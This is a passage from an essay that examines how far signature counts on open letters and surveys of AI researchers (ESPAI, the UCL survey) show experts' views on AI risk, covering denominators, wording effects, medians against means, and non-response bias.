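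Peter Wildeford told Nolan that the signatories "don't want a pause". He had talked with many of them, so his remark is better evidence of what they want than the statement itself, which people can sign whether or not they want a pause. The total counts three signatories from OpenAI equally, though their views differ. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment, wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Another, who posts as @viemccoy, wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Dean Ball does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to plan for one.

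### The missing denominator

About 400 scientists signed the October 2026 letter that called for standards to contain AI models. Whether that is a lot depends on how many people could have signed. *What are AI researchers worried about?* describes a University College London (UCL) survey for which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) identified 165,226 people who wrote AI papers posted online between January 2020 and February 2024. Four hundred is 0.24% of that number.

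An opponent of the letter might conclude that more than 99% of AI researchers declined to sign it. That would be wrong, because the organisers never asked most of them. (Some of the 400 work on computer security and may not be among the 165,226 at all.) The number of signatures is roughly

signatures = N × a × s × r,

where N is the number of researchers, a is the share whom the organisers reached, s is the share of those people who agree with the text, and r is the share of those who agree that then sign. For 400 signatures, a × s × r must equal 0.24%, but very different levels of support are compatible with that. Suppose that half of the people who agree with a letter bother to sign it. If the organisers reached 1,000 researchers, then 80% of those researchers agreed. If they reached 20,000, only 4% did. The list gives a minimum, about 400 people who agreed enough to sign, and no estimate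 of the total.

Investigators can use the same wording to estimate agreement if they put it to a sample and count the people who disagree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes two surveys that did this with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence about the risk of extinction. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the sentence, and in 2024 about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Neither group has special knowledge of AI, but the center's list of several hundred eminent names could not have shown that support differed so much between groups, or that most of the students did not agree.

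Company staff are easier to count than researchers. On the evening *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, the AI researcher Andrew Trask counted the signatories from three companies and divided by the number of employees that LinkedIn, a professional networking site, showed for each. Mowshowitz reproduces the results:

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
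| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| All three | 4.2% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

These shares depend heavily on who is counted. LinkedIn's totals include salespeople and lawyers. If a third of OpenAI's staff do technical work and all its signatories come from that third, the share among technical staff is 10%. Some of the Google signatories may work outside DeepMind, and Google as a whole has well over 100,000 employees, so the company-wide share could be below 0.2%. Mowshowitz points out that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed, probably because the organisers concentrated on them.

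A 4% share can't establish a consensus, although Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan there was "such strong consensus on this point" in the industry. The share also doesn't show that the other 96% object, since many of them may never have seen the statement before it was published. The fivefold difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is hard to interpret, because Anthropic's staff may worry more or the organisers may have known more people there.

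A count of names becomes informative when nearly everyone in a group signs. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. That is a large majority of the staff, regardless of how many the organisers had reached. The count does not show whether they all meant it, because many also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put in doubt.

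### Petitions on climate, evolution and Covid-19

The Oregon Petition shows that a long list of scientists' signatures does not prove a claim. Its signatories deny that there is convincing evidence that greenhouse gases will cause "catastrophic heating of the Earth's atmosphere", and they urge the United States to reject the Kyoto climate agreement, according to Science News' *When Is a Consensus on Climate Not a Consensus?* By October 2016 the organisers claimed 31,487 signatures, nearly 80 times as many as the AI containment letter has, even though the evidence for dangerous warming was strong.

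Snopes' *30000 scientists reject climate change* notes that the organisers required only a bachelor's degree in a science or a related field. Of the signatories, 9,029 had doctorates, 12,715 had only a bachelor's degree or its equivalent, and 2,586 were physicians or vets. Few of these degrees show much about a person's knowledge of the climate. The petition's wording also helped make the list long, since a scientist who accepts that emissions warm the planet could sign while doubting that the result will be catastrophic.

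The blog Scholars and Rogues makes a weaker objection, that 31,487 is a small percentage of the science degrees awarded or of the membership of the big scientific societies. This is a fair answer to a politician who claims the petition disproves a consensus. But the scientists who did not sign may never have received the petition, so their missing signatures don't show that they disagree with it. Similarly, the 0.24% figure does not show that AI researchers oppose containment standards.

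A parody petition avoids part of this problem. Creationist groups in the United States circulate lists of scientists who doubt evolution. The National Center for Science Education (NCSE) responded with Project Steve, a statement supporting evolution that is open only to scientists named Steve, Stephanie or something similar, in honour of the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. NCSE's *Project Steve Frequently Asked Questions* lists 1,500 signatories as of February 2025. About 1% of Americans have a qualifying name, so NCSE infers that these signatures correspond to 150,000 scientists. That estimate is a little high, because such names are four times as common among men. If three-quarters of scientists are men, about 1.3% of scientists qualify, and the estimate falls to about 115,000.

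The comparison with the creationists' list is more convincing than either figure. In April 2012 Project Steve had 1,202 names, and the Discovery Institute, the best-known of the groups that doubt evolution, had 840 names without any restriction on first name. One would expect about eight of those 840 to be Steves. The comparison doesn't require knowing how many scientists are called Steve, because that number is the same for both sides. If one organisation tried harder to collect names, that might explain a ratio of two or three, but hardly one of more than a hundred.

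Project Steve works because a person's first name is unrelated to their opinion of evolution. Survey researchers draw random samples so that selection is likewise unrelated to opinion. The Steves still had to choose to sign, though, and NCSE says they realise "science is not conducted by voting".

Two rival statements about Covid-19 are harder to judge. In October 2020 three professors, from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford, published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed protecting the people most vulnerable to the virus while others returned to work and school. Other scientists responded with the John Snow Memorandum, which rejected this approach. Within days the declaration's website claimed signatures from 9,510 medical and public health scientists, 25,049 medical practitioners and 445,902 "concerned citizens", according to The Hill's *White House officials promote herd immunity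 declaration signed by fake names*. A copy of the website in the records of Britain's Covid-19 inquiry, *Great Barrington Declaration* (2023), shows about 937,000 signatures in August 2023. About 93% of the early signatories had signed as members of the public, so the growing total mainly measured popular support.

Many people believed that the Great Barrington Declaration represented a minority view among experts. Ioannidis, in *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow*, tried to test this by comparing the most prominent signatories on each side. He concluded that both lists included many highly cited scientists, but that the signatories of the John Snow Memorandum had much larger social media followings, which may have made their view look dominant. The blogger Orac (2022), in *John Ioannidis vs the science Kardashian*, objects that the study relied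 on the "Kardashian index", a measure of fame relative to citations that its inventor meant as satire.

A more basic weakness of the study is that the organisers of each statement chose its most prominent signatories. Those signatories' citation records therefore show whom the organisers could recruit, not how opinion divided among epidemiologists. It is also odd that Ioannidis wrote the study, since he had argued in 2020 that signatories' credentials carry little weight. Even if he was asking what experts believed and not who was right, a comparison of two hand-picked groups can't answer that question.

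### A letter against "AI doom"

BCS, the professional body once called the British Computer Society, organised a reply to the AI warnings of 2023. BCS began collecting signatures on 7 June, a week after the sentence about extinction appeared, and reported more than 1,370. The signatories declare that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and will be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right". They also want professional standards and "fully resourced regulation".

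Most people who worry about AI could accept everything after the first clause, and BCS did not tell people they were endorsing that clause. *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, the page where they added their names, says that by signing "you agree the UK can help lead and implement international standards". Yet BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said the letter showed that the tech community did not believe in a nightmare of evil robot overlords. BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* reported his claim under a headline that called all the signatories experts. Parmar drew a conclusion about a whole profession from a list of signatures with no denominator, on a point that some signatories may hardly have noticed.

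The BCS letter is poor evidence that British technologists were calm about AI. If its signatories were like those Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, quite a few signed because they liked the part about standards.

### False names, pressure and money

Petitions that anyone can sign online or by post receive false names. According to DeSmog's *Oregon Petition*, the signatures on that petition included a "Dr. Halliwell", named after one of the Spice Girls, and its organiser said that with thousands of signatures "there's no way of filtering out a fake". The Hill reports that the Great Barrington Declaration had dozens of false signatories, such as "Dr. Person Fakename", as well as 18 self-declared homeopaths and about 100 therapists, including massage therapists and hypnotherapists.

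Some of the false names came from opponents. The Washington Examiner reported that the journalist Nafeez Ahmed announced he had signed as "Mad Scientist" with an invented Harvard doctorate. His hoax showed that the website did not check signatures, but it is not evidence of how many real scientists agreed. The few dozen jokes and 118 dubious practitioners are a very small part of the claimed 34,559 scientists and practitioners.

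It matters more whether outsiders can check the remaining signatures. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *‘The Science’ Revolts* reports that the organisers of the Great Barrington Declaration took the names down and said they would publish signatures "after approval". Gigafact's *Have authors of the anti-lockdown ‘Great Barrington Declaration’ shared the identities* (2020) found that six weeks later they had still not identified some 50,000 practitioners and specialists they claimed as supporters. BCS published only a selection of its names, from people who had consented. Project Steve lists each signatory's degree and institution, which makes a false entry easy to find.

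The organisers of the 2023 pause letter had similar trouble. LeCun had to deny that he had signed, and Mowshowitz wrote at the time that worries about false signatures had halted the processing of new ones. This may explain why Struckman and Kupiec counted more than 50,000 signatures within two months, while later accounts give a little over 30,000.

A genuine signatory may still have signed under pressure. Ioannidis argues that senior academics coerce junior colleagues when they invite them to sign something, however relaxed the invitation sounds, because the juniors depend on them for their careers. The same could happen in a company. Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and nearly half of the early signatories worked for them. Anthropic may simply attract people who worry about AI, but readers can't tell from the names who signed out of conviction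 and who signed out of deference. Employers can also keep names off a list, as Hinton's silence while he worked at Google shows.

Scientists who publish in a journal usually have to disclose their financial interests, but signatories of a petition hardly ever do. These interests can favour signing or not signing. A pause in 2023 would have given Elon Musk's new AI company time to catch up. BCS registers computing professionals, so it would benefit from Parmar's proposal to require that "licensed and ethical professionals" build AI. Staff of AI companies often own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, which gives them a reason not to sign, though they might gain if new rules hurt smaller competitors. Political interests matter too. The free-market institute that organised the Great Barrington Declaration had earlier cited the Oregon Petition approvingly, according to the Grantham Research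 Institute.

O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. That is sensible, but it can't mean ignoring them, because the people who know most about unreleased AI models are nearly all paid by the companies that build them. A better rule is to give a signature more weight when it goes against the signatory's interests and much less when it serves them.

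### What signatures can prove

A signature is good evidence of what the signer believes, especially if the signer is well informed and had something to lose. The chief scientists who signed *Pacing the Frontier* can see models that outsiders cannot. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, so their staff probably risked little by signing. Signing was probably riskier at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg was publicly arguing for optimism about AI. The signatures of Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment, Summer Yue, are therefore stronger evidence of their beliefs than most of the other signatures are.

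A short list can also refute a sweeping claim. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are enough to disprove the claim that no serious AI researcher fears a catastrophe, however many researchers disagree with them. Similarly, LeCun's refusals and the BCS letter refute the claim that all experts are alarmed, and the Great Barrington Declaration refuted the claim that all epidemiologists supported lockdowns. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the UCL survey, concludes that AI researchers "do not speak with one voice". Lists of signatures could have shown that without a survey, but they could not have shown how many researchers are on each side.

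Signatures can also let people see who agrees with them, which an anonymous survey can't. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote beside *Pacing the Frontier* that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose that 1,000 engineers privately want a plan for slowing down, but each will say so at work only if at least 200 colleagues openly agree. All of them stay silent, and each takes the others' silence for disagreement. If organisers collect 300 names in private and publish them together, the other 700 can speak up, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. This may be why *Pacing the Frontier* appeared with more than a thousand names.

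A survey of the same engineers would give a better estimate of how many want a plan, but none of them would learn from it whom to call at a rival company. Officials can use the names too. A reader who sometimes talks to policymakers commented under Mowshowitz's post that credible public signals give them cover to take a wider variety of actions.

A public letter can mislead readers about its signatories' views if the text doesn't match them closely. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post about the 2023 pause letter, someone who had seen the work behind it said the hope was to make it common knowledge that many people feared what would come after GPT-4. The letter did spread that belief, but it also led people to think that the signatories expected a catastrophe and wanted a six-month pause, which was untrue of many whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed. The 2026 statement's milder wording was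 harder to misunderstand, though some journalists still reported it as a call to slow down.

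## How survey questions shape the risk figures

Two large surveys of AI researchers, from October 2023 and the summer of 2024, seem to contradict each other about existential risk. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In 2024, only 3.4% of researchers' answers about what worried them most were about existential risk. Supporters and opponents of slowing AI down can therefore each quote an accurate figure that seems to support their side.

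### Probabilities in one survey, worries in the other

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 of them answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

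For one question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts also randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the usual meaning of existential risk.

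Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the averages in a preprint with the same title. The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, and the mean is the ordinary average.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar because people cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
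| Extinction or similar from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

O'Donovan and colleagues did not ask for such probabilities in the UCL survey, which ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They analysed 4,260 questionnaires from people who had written AI papers. Most questions offered fixed choices, but one was open: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It drew 3,718 written answers. A researcher read a tenth of these and drafted 65 categories. The team then cut the list to 51 and assigned each answer to up to three categories.

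Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. Another 4.0% concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will pursue what people want and stay under human control.

These small figures depend partly on how finely the team divided the subject. It had separate categories for advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%). Together with existential risk and alignment, these total 12%, or somewhat less if some answers carried two of the labels. That would be more than any single category, but merging malicious use with misuse would give up to 20%. Regrouping therefore shows that 3% is the lowest of several defensible figures, but not that extinction is the main worry of AI researchers.

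### How both results can be true

People can think a disaster is possible without it being their main day-to-day worry. Few homeowners would mention a fire that destroys their house if asked what worried them most about it, and more would probably mention damp or the mortgage. But the same people might say 1% or 2% if asked how likely such a fire is in the next fifty years, and most of them buy insurance.

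Similarly, a researcher may be certain that AI is already spreading misinformation and also see a 10% chance that it eventually causes human extinction. In ESPAI, this person counts among those who gave extinction at least a 10% chance, but in the UCL survey they may well count under misinformation. If both surveys described the same 100 researchers, about 47 would give extinction at least a 10% chance, and three or four would name it as their greatest worry. Both results can be true if most of the 47 worry more about something else.

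Conversely, a researcher might put the chance of extinction at 1% and still name it first, because nothing else would be as bad. The UCL figure therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the probabilities researchers would give.

In ESPAI, AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents to rate how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86% of them, and 79% said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh. The same survey produced the alarming extinction figures, but more of its respondents were concerned about misinformation than about such a catastrophe, much like the UCL respondents.

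The categories also overlap. In ESPAI, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI would help dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Someone who feared this most would probably be counted under malicious use in the UCL survey, while in ESPAI the same fear could raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from future AI advances.

The two surveys found fairly similar views on the overall balance of good and bad. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones.

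O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for forecasts reveals very little about the diversity or uncertainty of researchers' views. They are right that a single number doesn't show what a respondent had in mind, but the ESPAI team published the full range of answers, which is so wide that the diversity is easy to see. A question about "one thing", by contrast, leaves out whatever a person would have listed second.

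O'Donovan and colleagues also infer from respondents' worries that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. The answers don't fully support this, because someone who names misinformation as a worry may also think superintelligence is likely. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human ability across the board) is inevitable.

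### What a median of 5% means

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says that when the preprint appeared in January 2024, news outlets reported in headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Those outlets misread the median.

If nine researchers put the chance of extinction from future AI advances at 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 70%, their median answer is 5%. Only two of them gave that answer, so the median isn't a belief the group shares. The mean is about 16%, and four of the nine answers are at least 10%. These invented answers closely resemble the real survey answers, the middle half of which spanned 19 percentage points, probably from 1% to 20%.

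If the most worried of the nine respondents changed their answer from 70% to 10%, the mean would fall from 16% to 9% and the median would stay at 5%. The median is therefore safer when some respondents answer carelessly or exaggerate. But a reader who considers every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, because it gives the high estimates equal weight. By that reasoning, the headline understated the danger respondents saw. Both numbers summarize opinions, unlike the failure rate of a machine part, which can be measured.

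People also tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while opinion changes and then jump to 10%. The median for an "extremely bad" effect was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but between 2022 and 2023 the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. If another 2% or 3% of respondents had answered 10% in 2022, the median would have fallen from 10% to 5% the next year, and reporters could have said that fear of catastrophe had halved.

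An older survey shows how easily readers can mix up the two averages. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports answers that 170 experts gave in 2012 and 2013. Their median date for a 50% chance of machines that could do most human professions was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and one person choosing 5000 instead of 2040 would have raised the mean by about 18 years without changing the median. Both averages exclude the seven people who answered "never".

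Müller and Bostrom reported a mean chance of existential catastrophe of 18%. ESPAI's 5% is a median, so comparing the two figures exaggerates any fall in experts' concern. ESPAI's mean for a very similar question was 9%. The remaining difference may have a lot to do with whom Müller and Bostrom asked, since most of their answers came from people at conferences they had organised or hosted.

The headlines were also wrong about which outcome the 5% describes. In its *FAQ*, a reply to critics, AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction and how much to permanent disempowerment or something similar. Some respondents wrote in comments that they had other outcomes in mind, and AI Impacts thinks the share for literal extinction may be low.

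### Changes of wording that should not matter

Researchers who had stable, well-considered probabilities would give consistent answers to equivalent questions. The ESPAI respondents often didn't, and the clearest examples concern dates.

AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, and say they do not know the cause. The occupations question made respondents consider surgeons and lorry drivers first, and they may have found it harder to imagine machines replacing these workers. Only the tasks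 question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which may also have made its date earlier.

The format of a question about dates also affects the answers. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and asked the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% point was 17 years away for respondents given probabilities and 34 years away for those given years. The format should make no difference, since both groups supplied three pairs of a year and a probability.

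The investigators arrived at the year 2047 by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and averaging the curves, so it need not be a date that any respondent gave. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement, so the published date also depends on choices the analysts made after collecting the responses.

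The median answer to the risk questions was 5% for extinction from future AI advances of any kind, but 10% for extinction because people cannot control advanced AI. No one could coherently hold both views, because extinction through loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general.

No respondent saw both questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and two large random groups should hold similar opinions. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error, which chance alone would rarely produce. The medians in 2022 were also 5% and 10%. A likely explanation is the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story can seem more probable than a general one because it is easier to imagine.

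The doubling of the median, the figure that most people quote, makes this effect look bigger than it was. The share of respondents who answered 10% or above rose only from 47% to 51%, but because it passed half, the median jumped from 5% to 10%.

The format of the "extremely bad" question may have had a larger effect. It asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and "extremely bad" could include outcomes other than extinction or disempowerment. Both features should have raised the estimates, but the mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for extinction from future AI advances. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which probably lowered their answers because giving more to catastrophe meant giving less to another outcome. Grace and colleagues describe the questions' results as close, which is true of the medians but not of the means.

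With an agree-or-disagree question, respondents don't have to estimate a probability, but each has to decide how likely an outcome must be for them to agree. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Two respondents who both put the chance at 5% could give different answers.

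These effects change the risk figures by a factor of about two. Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far larger effect in 2023 among American college graduates. According to AI Impacts, they gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than with the usual wording. A 5% risk lowered by six orders of magnitude would be 1 in 20 million.

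If AI researchers reacted the same way, the 5% would mean almost nothing. AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the chance is tiny but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. It adds that the many respondents who gave 10% or 50% are unlikely to have meant minuscule risks. The lightning result also comes from a single experiment, and the examples may have lowered people's answers too much.

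That is a good argument against the idea that respondents who write "5%" mean "one in a million". It is less convincing against the suspicion that many respondents have no settled number and produce one to suit the question. AI Impacts could easily test this by giving a random tenth of its next sample the lightning version.

Even opinion questions that don't ask for probabilities can give quite different results. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, each worded differently. The share of adults who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%.

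### Does the question plant the idea?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 ESPAI questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He also objected that respondents sometimes had to assume that somebody would eventually build high-level machine intelligence. Not every researcher expects this, and 24% of the UCL respondents disagreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable. But the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the risk figures. Of the four risk questions, only the one about an "extremely bad" effect included it, and that question had the lowest mean.

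Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions encourage speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. But the estimates went up when AI Impacts specified a cause, the loss of human control.

AI Impacts also asked respondents how likely it was that some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was below an even chance for only one trait, "take actions to attain power". So we can't assume that respondents who gave extinction a 10% chance were thinking of machines that seize power.

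Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously. AI Impacts adds that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. The anonymised data are public, so anyone can test directly whether the order of the questions matters by comparing the extinction estimates of the two halves.

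AI Impacts also points out that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median answer of 5%. This helps to answer the suspicion that committed activists filled in the questionnaire in large numbers, but it does little to show that the question's wording didn't influence the answers. Someone who "can't remember thinking about this" has to invent a number on the spot, and is the sort of person the wording might sway.

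Researchers were divided over the risk from AI long before effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with that risk, existed. Some critics blame the movement for the risk figures because its funders have supported AI Impacts, but a poll from the early 1970s already showed the division. The British computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 colleagues, and Müller and Bostrom quote his summary. Of those who answered a question about an eventual takeover by intelligent machines, about half considered the risk negligible and most of the others considered it substantial.

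The ESPAI respondents did not simply go along with alarm about AI either. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely.

A question about extinction prompts some people to consider a subject they would not have raised themselves. This prompting can't easily explain why nearly half gave an answer of 10% or more when they were free to type 0 or 1. Their answers are decent evidence that many AI researchers will not rule out a catastrophe when asked about it, but poor evidence that they think about it often.

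### High risk and high benefit together

A survey that sorts researchers into the worried and the hopeful will misplace many of them. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*, measured perceptions of risk and benefit separately among 2,352 AI scientists. They then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results, which include a comparison with the public:

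| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists, about 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. The investigators called this group "ambivalent", a name they chose after the method had identified it. The name doesn't necessarily mean that these scientists were undecided, since a person can be quite sure that a technology is both very useful and very dangerous.

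The ESPAI answers show the same pattern. Sixty-four percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad effects. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Among those who expected bad outcomes, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Someone could accurately describe many of these researchers either as optimists or as people who fear a catastrophe.

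### Answers from 2023 and 2024

The ESPAI respondents answered about seven months after the release of GPT-4, and the UCL respondents answered the following summer. AI has since advanced much faster than the ESPAI forecasts implied. In 2023 the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by around 2050. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's agents had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

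The forecast was that it would take 19 years before AI could start from a one-sentence question and write a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference. *Pacing the Frontier* noted that by July 2026 the leading companies believed they could be close to automating such work.

Researchers who find that they underestimated the speed of AI may not give higher risk figures. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, the forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, but the mean probability of an extremely bad effect fell. Respondents may have found AI less frightening as it became more familiar, or the 2022 figure may have been partly noise, since only 559 people answered that question that year.

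More recent answers from the same series would help show whether the median researcher would still say 5%. AI Impacts held another round in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon", but it does not seem to have published them by early December 2026. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, but this measures their views on policy rather than their risk estimates.

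## Who answers the surveys and who does not

The risk figures from ESPAI and the UCL survey describe only the researchers who answered. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for the 2023 ESPAI responded, and the UCL survey had a lower response rate. Both surveys are therefore open to non-response bias, which careful question wording can't correct.

### What the missing answers could change

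Suppose investigators want to know what share of a group holds some view. Let r be the response rate, p the share of respondents who hold the view, and q the share of everyone else who holds it. Then

true share = r·p + (1 − r)·q.

In ESPAI 2023, 15% of the researchers invited to take the survey responded. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Nobody knows how the other 85% of those invited would have answered. The share among everyone invited could therefore be anywhere from about 9%, if none of the non-respondents would have given such an answer, to about 94%, if all of them would have.

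Neither extreme is plausible, so a more useful question is how much nonrespondents would have to differ from respondents to make the result badly wrong. For the true share to be only 25%, q, the share among nonrespondents, would have to be about 19%, a third of the share among respondents. That would mean about 35% of the researchers who see at least a 5% chance answered the survey, compared with only 8% of the others. The table shows the true share for smaller differences, with "worried" meaning anyone who would give at least 5%.

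| Worried researchers' likelihood of answering, relative to others | True share who are worried | Share among non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 58% | 58% |
| 1.5 times | 48% | 46% |
| 2 times | 41% | 38% |
| 3 times | 31% | 27% |
| 4 times | 26% | 20% |

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar calculation in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the results. Roughly 40% of respondents gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. If such people were three times as likely as others to answer, the true figure would be about 20%. Christiano thought a threefold effect was implausibly large, because even the biggest differences between groups, such as academics and industry researchers, were only about 1.5-fold. With a 1.5-fold effect, the true figure would be 30% or 50%, depending on whether they were more or less likely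 to answer.

That is reassuring about the 40% figure but less so about the median of 5%. A median of 5% requires at least half of researchers to give 5% or more, and the true share drops below half once worried researchers are about 1.4 times as likely to answer as others. So with quite an ordinary selection effect, the true median could be 2% or 3%.

An earlier survey did get a median of 2%. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in 2019 to 2,652 authors from two of the conferences that AI Impacts uses, and 20% replied. They defined the machines in question a little differently for most respondents, and only 373 people answered the question about long-run effects, so the gap between 2% and 5% may have nothing to do with who replied. But a modest difference in who replied could produce a gap of about that size.

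### Three response rates from one survey

The response rate of the UCL survey depends on who counts as a respondent. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the questionnaire and 5,318 completed it. The team analysed only 4,260, apparently because the others had not ticked "yes" on the consent form. These counts give response rates of 7.6%, 5.3% and 4.3%, respectively. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%.

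AI Impacts quotes the last, and sets UCL's 4% against its own 15%. That comparison flatters ESPAI, because the 15% counts everyone who entered any answer. AI Impacts also left out 1,607 email addresses that did not work, while UCL's percentages include every author on the mailing list. Counting both surveys at the same stages gives a fairer picture:

| Stage | ESPAI 2023 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|
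| Invited | 18,459 | 99,516 |
| Started | 2,778 (15.0%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Completed | 2,650 (14.4%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |
| Analysed | 2,778 (15.0%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |

ESPAI still got a better response at every stage, probably because AI Impacts paid people, which UCL did not, and sent more reminders. Because UCL's response rate was lower, the formula gives a wider range for its results. Among UCL's respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, but with a response rate of 4.3% the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. It is therefore inconsistent to dismiss ESPAI because of its response rate and then cite the UCL survey as a corrective.

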